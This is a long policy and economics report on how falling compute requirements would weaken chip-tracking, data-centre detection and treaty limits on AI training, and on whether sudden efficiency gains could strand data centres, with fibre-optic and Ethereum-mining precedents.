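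New chips are easier to register than old ones, because inspectors could follow each one from the few factories that make advanced processors and memory. Chips that have already disappeared from the records are a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

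Chips could also help report their location. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to show a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not to find the building it is in. Barnett recommends that governments require this feature in the next generation of chips and make sure owners can't switch it off. It would do little to locate the millions of chips already in use.

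Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. The H100 has counters that record its operations, memory use and power consumption, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging, not to withstand an owner with a reason to falsify the readings. One proposal would put as many as 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of the chip's area, and they would stop it once it had used up a licensed allowance. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip.

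Baker and colleagues also consider equipment outside the chip, which data centres could add to their existing hardware. Network taps would copy some of the data that chips exchange, and a computer that both sides trust would check whether the copied data matched the declared work. Power sensors would show whether the chips had used more electricity than that work required. The researchers find plausible answers to every technical problem they identify, but warn that without much more development and testing, a determined state could probably defeat both the on-chip and the external equipment.

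Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could begin first. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An efficiency gain weakens these methods too, because a room with 50 chips may need only a few people, while a data centre with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

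*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre where both sides could check sensitive information without revealing it. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was still recommending prototypes, test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre. If efficiency improved 3× per year in the meantime, training would be 27 times as efficient after three years.

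### How many chips a run needs

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If it works at 40 percent of that speed for a year, which has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, it completes

0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

A chip-year is the work one H100 does in a year, about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 chip-years, and a run of 10^24 takes about 79. The earlier tables assumed 30 percent of peak speed, so their chip counts are about a third higher. Sixteen H100s together deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, one five-hundredth of a 10^26 run.

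| Gain in efficiency | FLOP for a capability that used to take 10^26 | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 100× | 10^24 | 320 | 79 |
| 500× | 2 × 10^23 | 64 | 16 |

A 500-fold efficiency gain would take 5.7 years at 3× per year and 3.5 years at 6×. If a sudden tenfold gain came first, those times would fall to 3.6 and 2.2 years. At 60× per year, the highest rate Barnett cites, a 500-fold gain would take about 18 months even without a sudden jump.

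The required gain also depends on the number format and how busy the chips are. The 10^15 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. A developer who used 8-bit numbers and kept the chips busy half the time would get about 2.5 times as much work from them, so a 200-fold gain would be enough.

Memory limits how few chips a training run can use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them have 1,280. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store extra numbers for updating the model, so 16 chips can train a model of at most around 80 billion parameters. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion. An algorithm that cut the number of operations but not the size of the model might therefore save a large developer a lot of money without helping someone with 16 chips. The scale-dependent methods described earlier would also help that person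 less, because they give most of their benefit in large runs. For both reasons, someone with 16 chips would probably not get the full benefit of a 500-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP, and monitoring would remain effective somewhat longer than the arithmetic suggests.

### Finding smaller sites

Data centres are easiest to recognise by their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that becomes heat, which the site removes through cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The computers may fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a small building with a row of them looks unusual from above.

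A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing visible from outside would distinguish a site that small.

The best open evidence comes from software that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But the results fit what engineers know about cooling, so the drop in reliability for small sites is unlikely to be specific to this software.

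As the minimum size falls, there are more buildings to check. The table's worldwide count of data centres is a 2023 estimate that includes every kind of data centre and probably misses many in China.

| H100s or equivalent | FLOP in a year | Power | Data centres at least this large | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1 MW | More than at 10 MW, fewer than at 0.1 MW | Doubtful |
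| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

Inspecting every data centre above 10 megawatts would be similar in scale to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Inspecting every one above 0.1 megawatts would mean visiting 14 to 43 times as many sites as the Agency monitors. Inspectors would also have to search for hidden data centres, which presumably would not be on any list.

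Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres, because paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a steady amount of power day and night. The US government has identified 137 such mines. The power use of a 100-kilowatt data centre resembles that of millions of American businesses with refrigerators or night shifts. Combining the records with satellite images still helps, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power for its size.

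All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger would be difficult to conceal. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 chips, so a government may already be able to hide a site large enough for one. An efficiency gain would add to this weakness, and would matter most for smaller states and private groups, which couldn't hide 32,000 chips but might go unnoticed with a few hundred.

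### Accounting for the sites already known

Koopmanschap and Barten believe that detecting hidden sites would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect tracking chips and monitoring known data centres to hold up much better. If inspectors can follow each chip from the factory and establish what it does, it makes little difference whether a forbidden run needs ten thousand chips or ten. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

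That argument is sound if inspectors have a reliable record for each chip. It is weaker if they can only estimate a data centre's total work, which is all that power sensors would allow. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 8 percent of that capacity, and a run of 10^25 would use 0.8 percent. Inspectors who could account for 99 percent of the work could therefore rule out an undeclared run of 10^26, but not one of 10^25. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the smaller run would produce a model as capable as the larger run produced before.

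Large data centres would thus need more precise monitoring as algorithms improved, even though everyone knew where they were. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip records to leave the smallest margin of error, but these records are the furthest from ready, and owners may have to replace chips that lack secure hardware. Until they are ready, a very strict limit would require inspectors on site or force owners to shut down chips that could otherwise serve customers.

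### How low treaty proposals set their limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, four of which give numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would allow licensed runs up to 10^27 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest limits. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods.

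The last column of the table shows how much algorithmic efficiency would have to improve before a year of training on the largest cluster outside each regime could match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set | – |
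| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 500× |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | 80× |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | 8× |

If efficiency improves 3× per year, Aguirre's limit would hold for just under two years by this measure, Miotti's for four and MIRI's for almost six. A sudden tenfold gain would make Aguirre's limit ineffective immediately, and would leave Miotti's with less than two years and MIRI's with about three and a half.

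The lower limits protect better against efficiency gains but are harder to enforce. Inspectors have some chance of finding an undeclared cluster of 1,000 H100s, but neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal one of 17. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. An AI treaty could likewise cover only clusters that inspectors can find, but better algorithms would make the exempt clusters more dangerous every year.

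### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would have no oversight. Developers could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. The draft sets this lower limit because anyone can download some of the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

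Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips count as one group if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The limits on group size and training compute were chosen so that a group too small for inspectors to watch would also be too slow for a forbidden run.

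Each state would have 120 days to find all its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have to be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours. The draft borrows much of this from arms control. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities.

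Scher and colleagues accept that the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. To find small clusters, they rely on national authorities, which can demand reports from owners, search sales records, question technicians and investigate smuggling. That could work well in a country that wants to comply, but it gives other countries much less assurance about a government that is hiding its own project. In that case, the draft has to rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections.

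According to the paper, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size every year. The agreement's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 2 after two, and even a single H100 would be too many after about two and a half years. The agreement therefore also restricts research, as a later section discusses.

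A sudden efficiency gain is more worrying than a gradual one because it might come without warning. One estimate is that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, while Sanderson and colleagues found a factor of 20 to 50. A 7.2-fold gain would cut a safe limit of 16 H100s to about 2, and a gain of 20-fold or more would cut it to less than one.

The draft allows a faster response to such an event than any law described so far. The head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. The United States and China would then both have to agree to keep the change. But the newly covered clusters would still have to be found. If that took another 120 days, efficiency would meanwhile improve by a further 1.4× at the slowest rate and 3.8× at the fastest.

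### Why efficiency gains are hard to undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, rates how easily governments could reverse developments that might permanently take away their ability to restrain AI. He calls a state's refusal of inspections reversible because the state might change its mind. Chips that have spread to many unknown owners would be difficult to recover. He puts continued algorithmic progress in the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse.

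The rating is hard to dispute. Governments can confiscate chips or pay their owners to hand them over, but they can't make researchers forget a method. Better methods also make untracked chips a bigger problem. A government might accept the risk of 100,000 missing chips, but after a tenfold efficiency gain those chips could do work that previously took a million.

Barnett also worries about what happens after someone trains a dangerous model. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and nobody knows how one country could prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Monitoring would then have to cover inference too, down to very small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be too difficult. If an efficiency gain lets one developer train such a model unnoticed, inspectors can't fix that by lowering the limit afterwards.

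He admits that nobody can predict when it will be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell what a model will be able to do until it exists. He concludes that governments should start early with steps that cost little. They should find out where existing chips are, encourage small customers to rent computing time from cloud companies instead of buying hardware, and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. None of this requires them to decide now whether to halt AI development. These steps would also help with less ambitious rules, since a state that knows where its chips are can respond faster to an efficiency shock of any size.

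### Public research and monitored compute in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different arrangement, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, so dozens of companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* favours this over secrecy because outsiders could then judge the risks, and no single company or government would control the most powerful AI.

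Limits on compute keep public research from being dangerous. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan to regulate AI chips and lists its main rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove which code they had used. Eventually, either government could stop the chips remotely.

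The plan would exempt ordinary phones and computers from these rules. The essay cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all such devices worldwide, far too many for anyone to organise in secret. The plan leaves room for limits if consumer hardware were on course for about twice its present total, which the essay expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. But doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling the hardware, and it takes less than eight months if efficiency grows 3× per year. After a tenfold gain, 0.5 to 1 percent of the world's devices would be enough. The exemption is therefore safe only if governments also slow algorithmic progress, which the plan calls for.

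The weakness of Plan A is that publication gives a new method to monitored and unmonitored developers at the same time. Under secrecy, a covert project would have to steal the method or discover it independently, which would give regulators more time to prepare. But officials would learn of a published efficiency gain immediately, whereas today a company can keep one to itself for months.

In December 2026, backslashN warned that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for compute verification and gave Plan A as the example. The plan allows time for careful progress only while there are too few unmonitored chips to be dangerous. Another user drew the narrower conclusion that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

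Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He expects Anthropic's next, larger model to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These are guesses, but if they are right, someone with 16 H100s would need about 500 years to match Fable 5.0, and someone with 1,000 would need about eight. The disclosure does not mean that small clusters are dangerous now.

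Nesov's point is less reassuring about governments. Plan A puts the likely size of a covert Chinese project, before allowing for the chance of detection, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the combined computing power of that many H100 chips). A project that large could complete even the run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in about a month. High compute requirements wouldn't stop it, so the plan's safety would depend on finding it. Satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers are best at revealing sites of this size, but each further gain in efficiency would let the same project manage with fewer chips.

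## Would cheap training leave data centres stranded?

Cheaper training probably wouldn't leave most data centres idle for long, because their owners could use the chips for research or to serve customers. A sudden efficiency gain could still create a surplus of computing capacity lasting a year or more, which is long enough to bankrupt companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. The outcome depends largely on how much more AI people buy when its price falls.

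### When efficiency increases the use of chips

Economists describe that response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose customers buy Q units of AI work at a price p, where a unit might be one finished programming task:

Q = A × p^(−e)

A is a constant that reflects how useful people find AI. If algorithms become g times as efficient and the price falls g-fold, customers buy g^e times as much. Each unit now takes only 1/g of the compute, so total chip use changes by a factor of

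g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)

The table gives the results for a tenfold gain.

| Elasticity e | AI work bought | Chip use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by about two thirds |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | Roughly triples |

The extra use that follows a lower price is called rebound. If e is above 1, the rebound is large enough to raise total chip use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

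The formula assumes that compute is the only cost. If chips account for 60 percent of what a customer pays and the other 40 percent stays the same, a tenfold gain lowers the price by a factor of only 2.2. Chip use would fall unless e were about 3 or higher. Customers also spend their own time checking what an AI has done, and better algorithms may not reduce that time. But better algorithms also make stronger models possible, which raises A and brings in customers who had no use for the old ones.

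### How much compute goes to training

A gain that applied only to training would not reduce the compute needed for inference. The table shows how three developers have divided their spending on compute. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

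| Company and period | Spending on compute | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most | Less than a third |
| MiniMax (China), first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | 79% | 21% |
| Z.AI (China), first half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% | 5% |

Only a small part of spending on research and development compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.AI and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

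Suppose a developer uses 30 percent of its compute to serve customers and 70 percent for research and development, and a tenth of the research and development compute goes to final training runs. If a new method cut only the compute needed for final runs tenfold, it would free about 6 percent of the developer's total compute. But many experiments are small training runs, so the method could reduce their compute too. If it cut all research and development compute tenfold, and the developer did no extra research, it would free 63 percent of the total.

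A developer in a race is unlikely to stop there. Running every experiment with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as having ten times the research compute. By Tadepalli's formula, a company that kept all its chips would then progress 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). This fits Kaplan's remark that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute so that outsiders can follow the pace of its work. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, research by AI systems used about 12 percent of its research and development compute and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share used by automated research could grow a great deal if that research proves worthwhile, and the additional work would use the same chips.

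OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If all three divided it roughly as the figures above suggest, their final training runs took only 1 to 2 percent of the world total. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would add to that, but the share would probably stay small, so cheaper final runs alone could hardly leave the world's data centres empty. A method that made inference or experiments cheaper would be a bigger threat to data centre owners, and many improvements to a model's design make both cheaper.

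### What happened when AI got cheaper

On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's low training costs had attracted wide attention, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in American stock-market history. The fall made sense if customers were going to do the same work with fewer chips, meaning that the elasticity e was well below 1. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded on X by invoking the Jevons paradox, but Microsoft sells computing time and so has an interest in believing it.

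Nvidia's revenue kept growing, from $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, the last reported before its shares fell, to $115.8 billion in the same quarter two years later. Investors who sold in January were wrong about those two years, but the episode is a poor test of a sudden shock. DeepSeek's efficiency was only somewhat ahead of the normal trend, and models improved so much over the period that demand might have grown quickly at any price.

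The shortage of compute in 2026 is better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Yet Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. The heads of Alphabet and Amazon told investors the same in mid-2026, in remarks collected in Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*.

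Executives who sell compute have reason to describe it as scarce, so a buyer's spending is useful evidence. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 percent of its revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, the total included $5 billion of short-term commitments at prices well above those in the company's multi-year contracts. Anthropic would not have signed these deals if its algorithms had left it with spare chips.

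If better algorithms caused all the growth in compute, and chip use grew 2.6× per year, the formula would give an e of about 1.5 with efficiency growing 6× per year, or about 1.9 with efficiency growing 3×. These estimates are probably too high, because chips also got cheaper, models got better, and investors paid for much of the expansion before customers did. The shortage lowers the estimates, however, since people would have used more compute if they could have bought it.

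Direct studies of prices give less support to the optimists. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economics working paper, uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Its first estimates suggest that when prices fall, demand doesn't rise enough in the short run for the Jevons paradox to hold. The paper also found open models selling for 90 percent less than closed models of the same ability, so many customers evidently don't switch for price alone. Short-run estimates leave out the products that companies build once they are confident AI will stay cheap, which may account for most of the eventual rebound in demand.

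There were also signs in 2026 that customers were economising. Fortune (2026) reported that businesses had begun to treat tokens as an interchangeable commodity instead of rushing to buy more from the best models. Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, called this a "crack in the AI thesis". An index of spending on language models fell at about the same time. Citadel Securities points out that the index can fall because prices drop or users choose cheaper models, and that demand for infrastructure may still rise. The index tracks the price and mix of tokens, so without figures for volume it can't show whether that demand is falling.

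Sellers may also keep the savings. Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. When compute is scarce, a developer with a more efficient method can keep its price the same and earn a higher margin, so customers have no price cut to respond to.

The evidence suggests an elasticity above 1 over several years, but perhaps around or below 1 over a few months. This difference makes a sudden gain risky.

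### How a sudden gain could cause a temporary surplus

A tenfold efficiency gain spread over two years gives customers time to find new uses as the price falls. If the same gain arrived in a month, data centres would need a tenth of the chips for their existing work, while customers would still have to write software, retrain staff and negotiate contracts before they could use much more.

Suppose e is 0.5 immediately after a tenfold gain and rises steadily to 1.5 over the next two years. Suppose also that, without the gain, demand would have grown at the same pace as the stock of chips. At first only 32 percent of the chips would have work, and some would remain idle until e reached 1 a year later. After two years, customers would want about three times as many chips as existed.

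Even if e stayed at 0.5, growth in demand would eventually absorb the surplus. If underlying demand kept growing 2.6-fold a year and nobody installed another chip, demand would catch up with the existing stock in a little over 14 months. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose more than a year of sales, but the data centres would fill up again. In practice, chips already on order would prolong the surplus, while customers left waiting by the 2026 shortage would shorten it.

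Few chips would sit idle, because their owners would cut the rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates that an H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1.45 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 12 cents an hour before cooling. Recovering the chip's 2025 price of about $31,250 over five years takes another 71 cents an hour. If the rent fell from $2 an hour to 50 cents, the owner would lose money on the chip but would lose more by switching it off.

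A data centre can therefore be financially stranded while its chips run at full capacity. Low rents also limit the surplus, because they make AI even cheaper and attract more customers.

### Assets that last three years and assets that last forty

A data centre combines equipment with very different lives, and a surplus lasting a year would not harm all of it equally.

| Asset | Typical life | Other uses |
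|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About 3 to 6 years | Inference, research, rental to another developer |
| Buildings and cooling | Decades | Newer chips, ordinary cloud computing |
| Grid connections | Decades | Any large electricity user nearby |
| Power plants | Decades | Supplying the wider grid |

Companies depreciate chips, spreading the cost over each chip's expected life, but they disagree about how long that life is. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years in the same month. The choice of period affects reported profits considerably, since a $31,250 chip adds about $5,200 to annual expenses over six years and about $10,400 over three.

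Better algorithms and better chips affect old hardware differently. When Nvidia releases a faster chip, older ones become less competitive because they do less work for the same electricity. An algorithmic gain usually lets an old chip do more than before, so the chip loses value only if the market as a whole has too much compute. Some methods may not help older chips because they depend on large memories or low-precision number formats that those chips lack.

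Chips wear out within a few years, much sooner than power plants, so a surplus would not last long once owners stopped buying more. But when compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60 percent of it is less than a year old, so a shock would arrive before owners had recovered much of what they had spent.

Chips can also be switched from one use to another within the same data centre. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that cuts the share of compute it uses to make its models more capable from about two thirds to a fifth, and raises the share serving customers to 51 percent. The paper proposes this as a way to slow AI development deliberately, but a company whose research suddenly needed fewer chips could make the same change. It would have to find customers for the extra capacity, which would be easy in the shortage of 2026 but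 might not be possible in a glut.

Data centre owners can also rent spare capacity to other developers. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, built data centres quickly and then began renting some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. This works well when one developer has spare chips and its rivals are short of them. But if every developer adopted a published algorithm in the same month, they would all have spare chips at once.

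A data centre's long-lived assets, such as its buildings and power lines, are the hardest to move. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had more than 600 megawatts of computing equipment in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The buildings could house newer chips, but if nobody wanted them for computing, they would have little other value. The power lines would be useful only to another very large electricity customer in that part of Indiana. Power lines to data centres near cities with growing electricity demand would be easier to reuse.

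### Who would lose money

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its share on long-term contracts. A developer with such a contract has to keep paying even if it no longer needs the chips, so the cloud company loses money only if the developer renegotiates or fails.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Downing's figure agrees. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, the company would take about 20 years to spend $800 billion. But its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year (You), and if that growth continued, it would spend the whole sum in under two and a half years. Contracts of this size make sense only for a company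 that expects to keep growing very fast.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus, and its business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It could probably survive a bad year, depending on when the payments fall due. It also plans to set up its own data centres, which would expose it to the risk of losses on buildings and equipment, a risk its landlords now bear.

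Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best protected of the companies that rent out computing power. They earn large profits from other businesses, and they can use spare chips for their own products. A surplus would force them to write down the value of their chips and would hurt their shareholders, but it probably wouldn't threaten their survival.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, have much less protection. According to Fortune, Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion in bonds financing their data centres could be vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. The companies that owe this debt borrowed to build before they had signed tenants. Some neoclouds also borrow against their chips. In 2024 CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, arranged a $7.5 billion loan of this kind from a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar.

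Suppose a company borrows $25 million at 10 percent interest over five years to buy 800 H100s. It owes its lenders $6.6 million a year. If it rents out the chips 80 percent of the time at $2 an hour each, it earns $11.2 million a year and can easily pay. At 50 cents an hour it earns $2.8 million, less than half of what it owes, before paying for electricity. The lenders could seize the chips, but their resale price would have collapsed for the same reason as the rent.

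Even the richest companies have passed some of the risk to outside investors. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of its $27 billion Hyperion data-centre project in Louisiana. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can extend the lease. If it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must compensate the investors up to a fixed limit. The investors, who had expected the campus to last for decades, bear any loss beyond that limit.

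Households could end up paying too. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data centre normally recovers the cost through electricity bills over many years. If the data centre closes early, regulators may let the utility charge its remaining customers for the rest. Ohio tried to prevent this in 2025 by requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Such a rule protects households only while the data centre's owner is solvent, so utilities also have reason to demand collateral from neoclouds.

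A wave of failures would also make regulation harder, because lenders who seize chips want to sell or rent them quickly and have little reason to choose customers carefully. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $186 million at the 30 percent utilisation assumed earlier. A tenfold efficiency gain would cut the cost of the same capability to $19 million, and if rents also fell to 50 cents an hour, it would cost less than $5 million. The surplus of chips would therefore make dangerous training affordable to more groups than the algorithm alone would.

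## What happened when technical gains left fibre networks and mining chips surplus?

In both cases the hardware outlasted the business that had paid for it, and new owners got it cheaply. In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, just as a technical advance multiplied how much data each strand could carry. Many of the companies went bankrupt. In September 2022, a change to the software of the cryptocurrency Ethereum ended the main use of ten to twenty million graphics chips in a single day. Governments could still influence who owned the fibre because it stayed in the ground, but the chips were scattered among many buyers, and no authority recorded who they were.

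### How fibre capacity outran traffic

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. Early systems sent one stream of pulses down each strand. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many streams at once, each from a laser of a slightly different colour, and separates the colours at the far end. The capacity of a cable is then:

capacity = strands × colours per strand × data rate per colour

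By 2002 the best equipment could send 80 colours of light down a single fibre at 10 gigabits per second each, for a total of 800 gigabits per second. Traffic on all American Internet backbones combined then averaged about 300 gigabits per second. A carrier could get much of this gain by installing new equipment on cable it had already buried, similar to how a better algorithm gets more out of chips a developer already owns.

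The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), estimates that companies increased the fibre mileage of US long-distance networks fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while multiplexing raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, but demand grew only fourfold. The multiplexing gain equals 3.2× per year, close to the lowest estimate for AI algorithms. The glut arose without a sudden breakthrough because companies kept laying cable while the technology improved.

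Internet traffic was doubling every year, but it had started as a small share of total traffic. The table extends Odlyzko's figures for 1997 by four years, holding each growth rate constant.

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001, if the 1997 total is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other data networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
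| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

Many companies and investors believed Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the Web first spread. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, traces the later claim to a US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998, which cited UUNET, a large backbone operator owned by WorldCom. In a second message, he adds that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing their network's capacity, not its traffic.

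Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 25,000-fold in four years. If Internet traffic had grown that fast, the whole network would have had to carry about 2,500 times as much in 2001 as in 1997. A 500-fold expansion would have been far too small, so the building boom was reasonable for anyone who believed the forecast.

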